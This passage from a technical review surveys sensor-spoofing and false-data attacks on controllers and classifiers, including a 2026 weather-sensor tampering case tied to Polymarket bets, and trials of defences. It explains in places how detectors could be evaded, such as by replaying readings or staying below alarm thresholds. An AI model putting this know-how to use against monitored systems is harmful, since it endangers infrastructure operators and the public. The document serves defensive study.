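In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) gave false readings to an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent keeps a probabilistic estimate of demand, its trend and volatility. Each new reading moves the estimate part of the way toward that reading, as in filters that combine readings from motion sensors. The researchers trained the agent on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 200 hourly steps from 2019 and 2020.

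The estimate was usually off by about 403 MW. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 MW to the reading, about one and a half times this error. They reasoned that a smaller amount would look like ordinary error and that a much larger one would be easy to detect. The false readings moved the estimate further at each step, by up to 490 MW at the tenth. The estimate recovered within three steps of the attack's end. Language models that explained the agent's decisions to human operators did not flag any problem.

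The agent limited the effect of the false readings but did not reject them. By the tenth step, the estimate had moved by 82 per cent of the false amount, so a longer attack might have moved it almost all the way. Raval and colleagues tested only one size and one duration of attack. They did not test whether a simple statistical check on the readings would have caught it, though they say such a test is necessary to judge how serious the failure is.

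In this simulation, the agent's actions have little effect on later measurements. The agent can change generation by at most 5 MW per step, on a grid of roughly 50,000 MW, and the recorded demand doesn't depend on what it does. A 490 MW error in an estimate therefore can't cause a power shortage in this experiment. The same error might have mattered much more if the agent had a real operator's control over generation.

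The agent's estimate can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier's output either changes or stays the same. A 490 MW error would change an alarm for high demand only if the true demand was within 490 MW of the alarm's threshold. Neither the robot nor the demand agent used a temperature or motion sensor. The two experiments show how a decision system handles false input, but not how easily somebody could produce that input with heat or sound.

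### Access, equipment and people

Researchers decide how much access a simulated attacker has. Cash and colleagues tested part of that access on real equipment, but *BIoTA* and *SHATTER* assume the attacker also has detailed knowledge of the building, its control rules and its checks. A former employee of the company that installed the system might have this knowledge, but a stranger probably wouldn't. Incomplete knowledge can greatly limit the damage. In House A, an attacker with half of the k-means detector's training data could add 116 dollars to the monthly cost, while one with all of it could add 500 dollars.

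Real equipment may also respond differently from its simulated version. Tian and colleagues repeated their attack in a more detailed simulator, where the chiller and fan smoothed out some of the sudden drops in power. The overall error was still 9.18 kW, close to the first result. But a real chiller may have a minimum running time or a safety cut-out that neither simulator includes. *BIoTA* simplifies more, by assuming perfectly accurate sensors and the same heating or cooling load all year.

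The simulated occupants do even less than the equipment, and don't react to discomfort. When the attacker in *BIoTA* aimed for discomfort, the laboratory's temperature was off by more than 20 °F (11 °C) for about 53 per cent of the time that people were there. Real occupants would soon call maintenance. *SHATTER* considers whether residents would notice an appliance switching on near them, but it doesn't simulate how they would react to a cold kitchen or a warm bedroom. They might open a window, switch the system off or discover the attack. They might also turn up the cooling in the warm bedroom, which would add to the energy bill.

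## Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents provide evidence of attackers' access and motives, although the public often learns only some of the details. In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport twice recorded a sudden temperature rise on days when people had bet heavily on how warm Paris would get.

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

The thermometer belongs to a weather station run by Météo-France, the French national weather service. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

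On 6 April, the temperature averaged 18 °C all afternoon, then the reading suddenly rose to 22 °C at around 7 pm and dropped back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives more exact figures for 15 April. The temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly.

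No other station in the area recorded the jump, according to an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A real 5 °C rise would normally appear at more than one station, so the reading was probably false. However, a faulty sensor could also produce an isolated jump, so the comparison does not show that somebody falsified the reading.

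The evidence for tampering comes mainly from Météo-France, whose technicians inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data, it told DL News (*Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*). It has not said what the physical findings were, and its spokesman declined to answer further questions from Insurance Journal.

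The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's Office for Combating Cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was ongoing (Claims Journal, 2026). None of these accounts names a suspect.

### The winning bets

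Bets on Paris temperatures for the two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount that month. The table shows some of the winning bets.

| Day | Bet on the day's highest temperature | Stake | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21 °C | $735 | Won nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 15 April | Not 18 °C | $119 | Profit of $21,398 | NPR |
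| 15 April | 22 °C | $500 | Became more than $3,000 | DL News |

A winning Polymarket contract pays one dollar, so its price reflects how likely traders think the outcome is. The $119 bet returned about 180 times the stake, which means traders put the chance of any result other than 18 °C at about 1 in 180. A false reading earns a bettor the most when other traders consider the result settled, as they might on a cooling evening.

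The reports disagree on some details. Kennedy and colleagues say the winner on 6 April had bet on 22 °C, not 21 °C. The Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets* describes three accounts that made more than $280,000 by betting on 19 °C for 15 April. However, a bet on a high of exactly 19 °C would have lost that day.

A winning bet is also weak evidence against the person who placed it. When many people make cheap bets on unlikely temperatures, almost any surprising reading will win somebody a lot of money. Traders who follow the live readings can also bet after a jump has begun, without having caused it. The $119 bet is harder to explain this way. It was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the Irish Examiner reports that the trader seems to have placed it just before the jump. The trader later deleted the account. This is suspicious, but it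 doesn't show whether anyone was at the weather station, or who it was.

### The hairdryer theory

Many headlines about the case mention a hairdryer. The idea came from weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users, who suggested on online forums that somebody had warmed the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, calls this an unverified rumour. Gamblers also shared an AI-generated picture of a man pointing a hairdryer at a weather station.

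Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source near the sensor could raise the reading by several degrees within minutes. That makes the theory plausible but isn't evidence that anybody did it.

The drop in humidity also fits the theory. Weather stations usually report relative humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. Warmer air can hold more, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. If somebody had changed only the temperature reading in the data, the reported humidity would have stayed the same. But an intruder could have changed both readings, or an electrical fault might have affected both.

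The attack would be classified as in-band injection if somebody warmed the sensor, or as false data injection if somebody rewrote its data. The official statements don't establish which method was used. In its complaint, Météo-France alleges tampering with an "automated data processing system", which could cover either method, and ANJ says that weather sensors "may have been hacked". The physical findings on an instrument suggest that somebody interfered with the station itself, but the investigators have not confirmed this.

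### A fixed rule that trusted one thermometer

Polymarket took the highest temperature recorded at one station and paid everyone who had bet on it. It used a rule, not a learned model, so the case shows that false temperatures can change an automated decision with real money at stake, but not that they can mislead a classifier.

The rule was unusually easy to influence because it used the day's maximum. The jump on 15 April raised the maximum from 18.8 to 21.9 °C. If the reading had been 5 °C too high for all 12 minutes, the day's average would have risen by only 0.04 °C. The same error, held for ten minutes, would not make the empty office in the earlier occupancy example look occupied.

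The rule also could not recognise a bad reading, and Mealha points out that a betting market that takes its results from an official source cannot detect when the source is wrong. Weather forecasting systems normally weigh each measurement against nearby stations and an earlier forecast, so one strange reading has limited influence. Researchers are now testing learned forecasting models that skip this step and work directly from raw observations. Such a model might learn to ignore an isolated jump in the readings, but the Paris case provides no evidence either way.

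Hallali was monitoring the station because his company certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. This insurance pays out automatically when the weather meets certain conditions, without proof of a loss, so a false reading could trigger a payment just as it could win a bet. He also told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station's data for take-offs and landings. Falsifying the temperature to win a bet could therefore have endangered people who had no part in the betting.

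### How the betting platforms responded

On 19 April, Polymarket began using data from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, for its Paris temperature bets. It did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers. The bets no longer relied on the suspect thermometer, but they still relied on measurements from a single airport, so the same kind of attack could work there.

The case also drew attention to Polymarket's lack of identity checks. ANJ found that the platforms available to French and European users had no system for verifying who was betting, which makes it harder to link a suspicious bet to someone who had access to the sensor. On 16 July, the regulator ordered French internet providers to block the site on the legal ground of promoting illegal gambling, not the tampering. It had been looking into Polymarket since November 2024. In August, Polymarket announced a court challenge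 to the order, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

On 14 August, Kalshi, a rival platform, began settling bets on New York's highest temperature with figures from The Weather Company instead of the US National Weather Service (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and weather models before Kalshi uses them, and screens out physically implausible values. Such a check would probably have caught a 5 °C jump at a single station. However, Kalshi now depends on one company to judge which readings to reject, and that company has a commercial interest in the platform because it can earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts and trade.

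### Why somebody would falsify a reading

If somebody did warm the thermometer, the attack cost little and needed no knowledge of electronics or machine learning. One reading decided the result, and the attacker could profit from it directly. The same incentive exists wherever a person's own sensor determines a reward. Trippel and colleagues, for example, used sound to make a Fitbit record false steps, which earned points in a rewards scheme.

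Many attackers have no reason to falsify a reading, because they can reach the controller itself. In October 2026, attackers altered refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets, according to IBTimes UK's *French Supermarket Hack* (2026). They reportedly extended some freezers' defrost cycles to eight hours to delay the alarms, and hundreds of shops had to throw food away. Because the attackers reportedly changed the controllers' settings rather than spoofing their sensors, counting such incidents as sensor spoofing would exaggerate how often attackers use it.

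### Why incidents give no rate of attack

The Paris case became public because many people were watching Météo-France's readings and Polymarket's bets online, and members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both jumps in the readings. According to Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*, people who saw the first jump took it for sensor drift and then suspected a maintenance problem. They began to investigate only after the second, so a single jump might have been dismissed as a fault.

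The number of known cases depends on how many attacks happen and how likely people are to notice each one. One known case could result from a single attack that was certain to be noticed, or from 100 attacks that each had a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. The count also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because a failed attempt to change a temperature or step count usually leaves no victim to report it.

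Known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A large jump at a public weather station attracts more attention than a reading half a degree too high in a private building. An office worker who finds the heating off will probably call maintenance, not the police, and the technician may find nothing wrong with the sensor. But people who search for suspicious readings after a surprising win may mistake some ordinary faults for attacks.

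Neither the Paris case nor the supermarket attack involved out-of-band injection against a learned model, as far as the published accounts show. Researchers carried out the sound and radio attacks in the earlier sections as demonstrations, not as malicious attacks on systems that other people relied on. A malicious attack of this kind could be hard to recognise because the signal may leave no trace once it stops, and the owner of a classifier that already makes occasional mistakes may not find another wrong output unusual.

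## Trials of defences

A defence against sound or radio waves has to block the signal or detect it while it lasts. Engineers can build defences into the sensor, the software that checks its readings, or the model that makes the decision.

Trials are much more informative when the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it. In the *SHATTER* simulations, for example, the detector that scored better against crude attacks gave a careful attacker more freedom.

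### At the sensor

Some defences keep the attacker's signal out of the electronics. A case around a motion sensor weakens sound, a better low-pass filter removes the vibration before the converter samples it, and an amplifier with a wider range doesn't clip the signal. *Gyro-Mag* (Lee, 2025) reviews these methods and their drawbacks. The filter either limits how fast a movement the sensor can measure or needs many extra components, and the amplifier makes the sensor larger and more expensive. Manufacturers can't easily add any of these to devices they have already sold.

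The low-pass filter has to come before the analogue-to-digital converter. Once aliasing has turned a vibration into a steady false acceleration, a later filter can't remove it without also removing the steady reading that a real tilt produces.

Manufacturers can also change when the converter takes its samples. The aliasing attack needs every sample to catch the vibration at the same point φ of its cycle. With random sampling times, φ varies and the false amounts, A·cos(φ), average out to about zero. Alternatively, the sensor can take two samples half a vibration apart and average them. The false amounts then cancel:

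½·[A·cos(φ) + A·cos(φ + π)] = 0.

The true acceleration hardly changes in such a short time, so it survives the averaging.

Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, point out that changing the sampling can stop an attacker from controlling the readings but still leave them corrupted. With random sampling, the vibration remains in the data as noise, which might still be enough to make a step counter register steps. Changing the sampling also doesn't prevent clipping, which happens earlier, in the amplifier.

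Another option is to put a microphone next to the gyroscope to pick up the attacking sound. An attacker who knows about the microphone can't leave out the sound, because the attack doesn't work without it, but they can switch to a different attack. None of these defences stops someone who shakes a phone or warms a thermometer, and a case that kept out warm air would also stop the thermometer from measuring the room's temperature.

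### Learned checks on one sensor

Software can protect devices that people already own. Tharayil and colleagues' first defence, SDI-1, classifies a short series of readings from a gyroscope or magnetometer (the magnetic-field sensor that serves as a phone's compass) as normal or as showing an attack. For each phone, the researchers recorded 500 normal gyroscope traces while somebody walked or ran with the phone or shook it, or while it lay on a table or in a pocket. They recorded another 500 while attacking the gyroscope with sound.

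On these recordings, a medium-sized decision tree was 96 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the phone. But when the researchers first ran a tree live on a phone, it missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. They had combined the gyroscope's three axes into a single number, which hid the difference between an attack and ordinary movement. After they calculated features for each axis separately, live accuracy on two phones was about 98 to 99 per cent.

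A tree trained on known attacks may miss a new kind, so the researchers also trained a version on normal readings only. It was 99 per cent accurate on one phone but 72 and 75 per cent on two others, for which they had less data.

Tharayil and colleagues reproduced published attacks without adapting them to the defence. They acknowledge that an attacker who can choose the readings could defeat SDI-1 by replaying old ones, which look normal. SDI-1 can therefore detect crude disruption but not the more controlled attacks that matter most for a classifier.

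Hershkovitz and Oren, in *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System*, built a similar check into the phone's operating system, so existing apps don't need changing. Their detector is an autoencoder trained on the normal movements of 82 people. It protects against attacks that corrupt gyroscope readings, but not against attacks that set them to chosen values. The attacked phones were all lying still. The check also needs more computing power than older phones can provide.

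Birhan (2026), in *SIDE*, tested a learned check on temperature, using experiments from 2022. A neural network learned to predict an indoor thermometer's next reading from the previous ones. The software raises an alarm if the average prediction error over a series of readings exceeds

τ = μ + 6s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of this error on genuine data. For the attack, Birhan replaced the readings with those of a second thermometer in a hotter place outdoors. The check was 99.98 per cent accurate, or 98.2 per cent after Birhan compressed the network to about a third of its size for use on a small device.

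This test was easy because a fixed limit of 43 degrees would have caught every false reading without a neural network. The genuine readings averaged 36.9 degrees. The false ones averaged 47.8, and the lowest was about 43.5.

Birhan lists the study's limits, including that it used only one genuine and one impostor sensor and a single training run. Birhan also chose the threshold after looking at the test data, and the attacker did not try to imitate the genuine sensor. An attacker who lowered the reading by one degree over an hour would probably be much harder to catch, and in the earlier occupancy example that change would be enough to hide a person at work.

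### Comparing the gyroscope with the compass

A replayed gyroscope recording looks normal on its own, but another sensor may contradict it. Tharayil and colleagues' second defence, SDI-2, compares the gyroscope with the magnetometer. When a phone turns in a steady magnetic field, the field seems to turn the other way, so the readings should satisfy

dB/dt = −ω × B.

Here B is the magnetic field measured by the phone, ω is the phone's rotation rate and × is the cross product. Suppose the horizontal part of the Earth's field is 20 microtesla and a phone lying on a table turns at one radian (57 degrees) per second. The magnetometer's reading should change by 20 microtesla per second. If sound makes a motionless phone's gyroscope report the same rotation, the magnetometer's reading stays constant, so the two sides of the equation don't match.

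In live tests with sound and magnetic fields, SDI-2 was 97 to 99 per cent accurate on two phones and 96 per cent accurate on a small sensor board. On recordings from an iPhone SE, it was only 74 per cent accurate. Running it would shorten an idle phone's battery life by only 1.6 minutes. But SDI-2 doesn't identify which of the two sensors is giving false readings. The researchers suggest running SDI-1 on each sensor to find out, although that won't help if the false readings are a replay.

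Again, the attacks in this trial were not designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knew the equation could look for false rotations that the defence can't detect. If ω points along the magnetic field, the cross product is zero, so a false rotation around that direction causes no mismatch. Near the magnetic poles, where the field is almost vertical, an attacker could falsify a phone's heading with little mismatch.

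As with the imitated walks, comparing sensors can't reveal cheating that uses real movement. Tharayil and colleagues mention devices that Chinese students used to add 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour to their phones' step counts. If such a device rocks the phone, SDI-2 won't detect the cheating.

Lee's *Gyro-Mag* uses the same relationship to keep a device working during an attack. It calculates the rotation rate from the magnetometer and compares it with the gyroscope's reading. If the average difference exceeds 0.25 radians per second, the device uses the calculated rate instead. In simulated drone flights, *Gyro-Mag* raised the correlation between the attacked path and the normal one from 0.06 to 0.91.

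Lee also tested the method on 55,661 recordings of human movement from five public datasets. It raised a false alarm on 0.052 per cent of them. In 99.78 per cent, the path calculated with the substitute readings had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the path calculated from the real ones. Lee calls this figure "resilience", but the recordings contained no attacks, so it measures only how well the magnetometer can replace the gyroscope. About 82 per cent of the recordings came from one dataset. Of the 264 from PAMAP2, about 5 per cent fell below 0.9. Correlation ignores scale, so a path of the right shape but half the right length would still score 1.

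Lee based the alarm threshold on the weakest of three published attacks. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it and still add a false rotation of up to about 14 degrees per second. Lee did not test this. Lee also excluded magnetic attacks because the attacker would have to be within about 5 cm of the device.

### Comparing skin temperature with other body signals

No simple equation relates one body signal to another, so software has to learn the relationships. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* (Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) used eight signals from one person, including skin temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. One network learned from normal data to predict the next readings, and a second learned to recognise attacks from the pattern of prediction errors.

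The new detector had an F1-score of 94.3 per cent. Its false-alarm rate was 3.6 per cent, compared with 9.2 and 35.1 per cent for two standard methods. But the comparison favoured the new detector, which had trained on examples of all five attack types in the test, while the standard methods had not learned from labelled attacks.

In one of the five attack types, the attacker had a copy of the prediction network and chose readings that kept its errors small. This is closer to an adaptive attack than anything in the SDI or *SIDE* trials, but the attacker did not try to fool the second network, which makes the final decision. Alkhammash and colleagues also counted false readings as normal if they were off by less than half a standard deviation, so missing them did not lower the score. The test covered only 15 attack episodes on one person's data.

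### Checking events in a smart home

In a smart home, a door lock or lamp reports changes in its state, and these reports can trigger other devices. If an attacker fakes a report that a lamp is on, readings from a light sensor in the room may contradict it. In *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*, Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic introduced Peeves, a system that checks such reports against data from surrounding sensors.

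*Haunted house* (2022), also from Oxford, describes a two-week trial in an office with 48 sensors and 22 types of event. For 15 event types, the system detected more than 99.9 per cent of false reports without false alarms. Suppressed reports were harder to detect, but the system could catch most of them without false alarms for 11 event types.

The researchers also tested adaptive attackers. An attacker who waited for a favourable moment could fake only a few types of event and often had to wait a long time. A stronger attacker, who could change live sensor data at will, exposed a weakness in a system with a single classifier, so the researchers proposed a more secure version based on sensor fusion.

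In a later trial, Ozmen, Song and colleagues tested their own versions of Peeves and HAWatcher, a rule-based system. The trial, reported in the 2023 conference paper *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, used a studio apartment and a mock patient room with 16 sensors in total, measuring sound, light and temperature. HAWatcher caught all 24 ordinary attacks without a false alarm. But an attacker who waited for other events in the room and took advantage of them could evade 9 of its 12 rules and 8 of the 12 models in Peeves.

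These systems failed because different events can have similar effects on the sensors. A television and a lamp both brighten a room, so a light sensor's reading may not show which one is on. Ozmen and colleagues first changed the software to consider combinations of events, which stopped 64 per cent of the successful attacks on HAWatcher and 40 per cent of those on Peeves. Moving two sensors for HAWatcher and four for Peeves stopped the rest.

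The researchers repeated their search for weaknesses after the repairs, so the result doesn't depend only on the old attacks. They assumed that the sensor readings were genuine, and they tested Peeves rather than the fusion system from *Haunted house*. It therefore remains unclear how well a repaired system would resist an attacker who could also falsify some of those readings.

### Industrial detectors and synthetic readings

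An attacker who damages an industrial process can send false sensor readings to hide the damage from anomaly detectors. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four such detectors on data from water systems in *No Need to Know Physics* (2020). The attacker had recorded normal readings but didn't know the physics of the plant or the detectors' alarm thresholds. During each attack, the researchers replaced the readings with each sensor's average, random noise around that average, or old recordings.

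The table gives the share of abnormal moments that each detector flagged when the attacker could falsify all of its inputs. The detectors used different data, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| What the detector checks | Before the readings were replaced | Constant average | Random noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's usual pattern over time | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Learned rules linking sensors and equipment | 47% | 0.05% | 49% | 1.3% |
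| One sensor, predicted from its last 20 readings | 28% | 0% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors, each at two moments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A reading that never changes got past three of the detectors, though it would look suspicious to a person. A constant value is easy to predict, so the third detector found almost no error. Many of the rule-based detector's rules apply only when something happens in the plant, and nothing happened in the false data. Noise caused alarms because it varied too much, but when the researchers halved its size, the third detector missed nearly all the attacks.

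The last detector is a support vector machine that receives readings from three sensors and from the same sensors 100 time steps later, so it can check whether the readings fit together and change over time as they should. A constant value fooled it when the researchers trained it on readings from a single moment, and all three kinds of false reading fooled it when they trained it on one sensor at two moments. A version trained only on normal data was still robust, so the protection came from the relationships between readings rather than from training on attacks.

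A replay of all three sensors preserves these relationships, because the recorded readings occurred together. The jump from real to recorded data could have exposed the replay, but the detector missed it because it compares moments 100 steps apart. The detector still caught 77 per cent of abnormal moments when the attacker replayed two of the sensors, and 96 per cent when the attacker replayed one. A recording can be checked against present conditions only if at least one sensor still reports real readings. The jump in the Paris thermometer's readings stood out in the same way, because nearby stations didn't record it.

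Comparing many sensors is not always enough to detect an attack, though. The rule-based detector had 43 inputs, but replaying or freezing four of them reduced its detection rate from 47 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Apart from adjusting the noise, Erba and Tippenhauer did not tailor the false readings to each detector. An informed attacker could do at least as well, so the failures are strong evidence against the first three detectors. The last detector's success is weaker evidence in its favour, because the researchers did not try attacks optimised against it. They had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions. They could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results, so they tested it on a different dataset.

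### Training the model to withstand false readings

A developer can also make the classifier itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, software attacks the model during training, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The training looks for model weights θ that minimise the average of

max J(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ in S,

where x is a true input, y its correct class, J the loss and δ a falsification. S is the set of falsifications that the developer wants the model to withstand. The software has to search for a damaging δ for each training example, so if the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computing.

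*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes that adversarial training may not protect a model against attacks that differ from those it trained on. For example, a model trained to withstand small errors in every reading may still fail if an attacker replaces all the readings from one ankle sensor. Expanding the training to include this attack can reduce accuracy, because the model has to rely less on the ankle sensor even when its readings are true.

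The same study prepares a model for missing sensors, building on Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment with devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. During training, the researchers set randomly chosen inputs to zero and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate. For instance, if the nine ankle channels out of 23 are missing, the first layer multiplies the remaining signal by 23/14, or about 1.6. The model can give several activities a high score when it cannot distinguish between them.

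This lets the software look for the false device. Suppose the model gives "walking" a score of 0.9 with all three devices but only 0.1 without the ankle device. The high score then depends on the ankle device, so the software marks it as suspicious. It can then classify the activity from the other two.

The method missed fewer than 3 per cent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 6 per cent of normal data. It identified the false device in 92 per cent of cases, but only 72 per cent of the devices it flagged were actually false, so it often flagged genuine ones. Without an attack, the new model was about as accurate as the original. Leaving out a device could cause more errors. Without the ankle device, only 71 per cent of the windows labelled "climbing stairs" were correct.

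The attacker in this trial knew the model and trained the false signals against it, but did not try to evade the check. The researchers argue that evasion is impossible, because if a false device changes the output, removing it must change the output too. This holds only if the honest devices' readings are enough to distinguish the activities. When the attacker used the wrist device to make standing look like sitting, the check identified the wrist device in only 79 per cent of cases. An attacker who knew about the check could choose activities that are hard to distinguish without the false device.

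Voting and robustness certificates, by contrast, hold within their stated limits even if the attacker knows the defence.

### What a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means

Attacks are common in most of these trials but probably rare in ordinary use, where most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector checks an office thermometer every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. It raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks and detects 90 per cent of false readings. If an attacker falsifies ten of the year's readings, the detector raises about nine correct alarms and 526 false ones.

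The share of alarms that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of checks that take place during an attack. Here it comes to 1.7 per cent, so a technician would investigate about 58 false alarms for every real one. Detecting every false reading would raise the share only to 1.9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 15 per cent.

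More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a phone that checks its gyroscope once a second would raise 864 false alarms a day. Even at *Gyro-Mag*'s rate of 0.052 per cent, it would raise about 45.

The office could wait for three alarms in a row before calling a technician. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be one in a million if they were independent, but sunlight can fall on a thermometer all afternoon and cause one false alarm after another. Waiting also gives the attacker up to half an hour to change the heating.

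Some responses, such as temporarily using a second sensor, cause so little disruption that many false alarms are tolerable. Others can give the attacker what they want. Hershkovitz and Oren suggest that a game could ignore suspicious gyroscope readings, while a drone might land. An attacker with a loudspeaker could then force the drone down even if they couldn't steer it.
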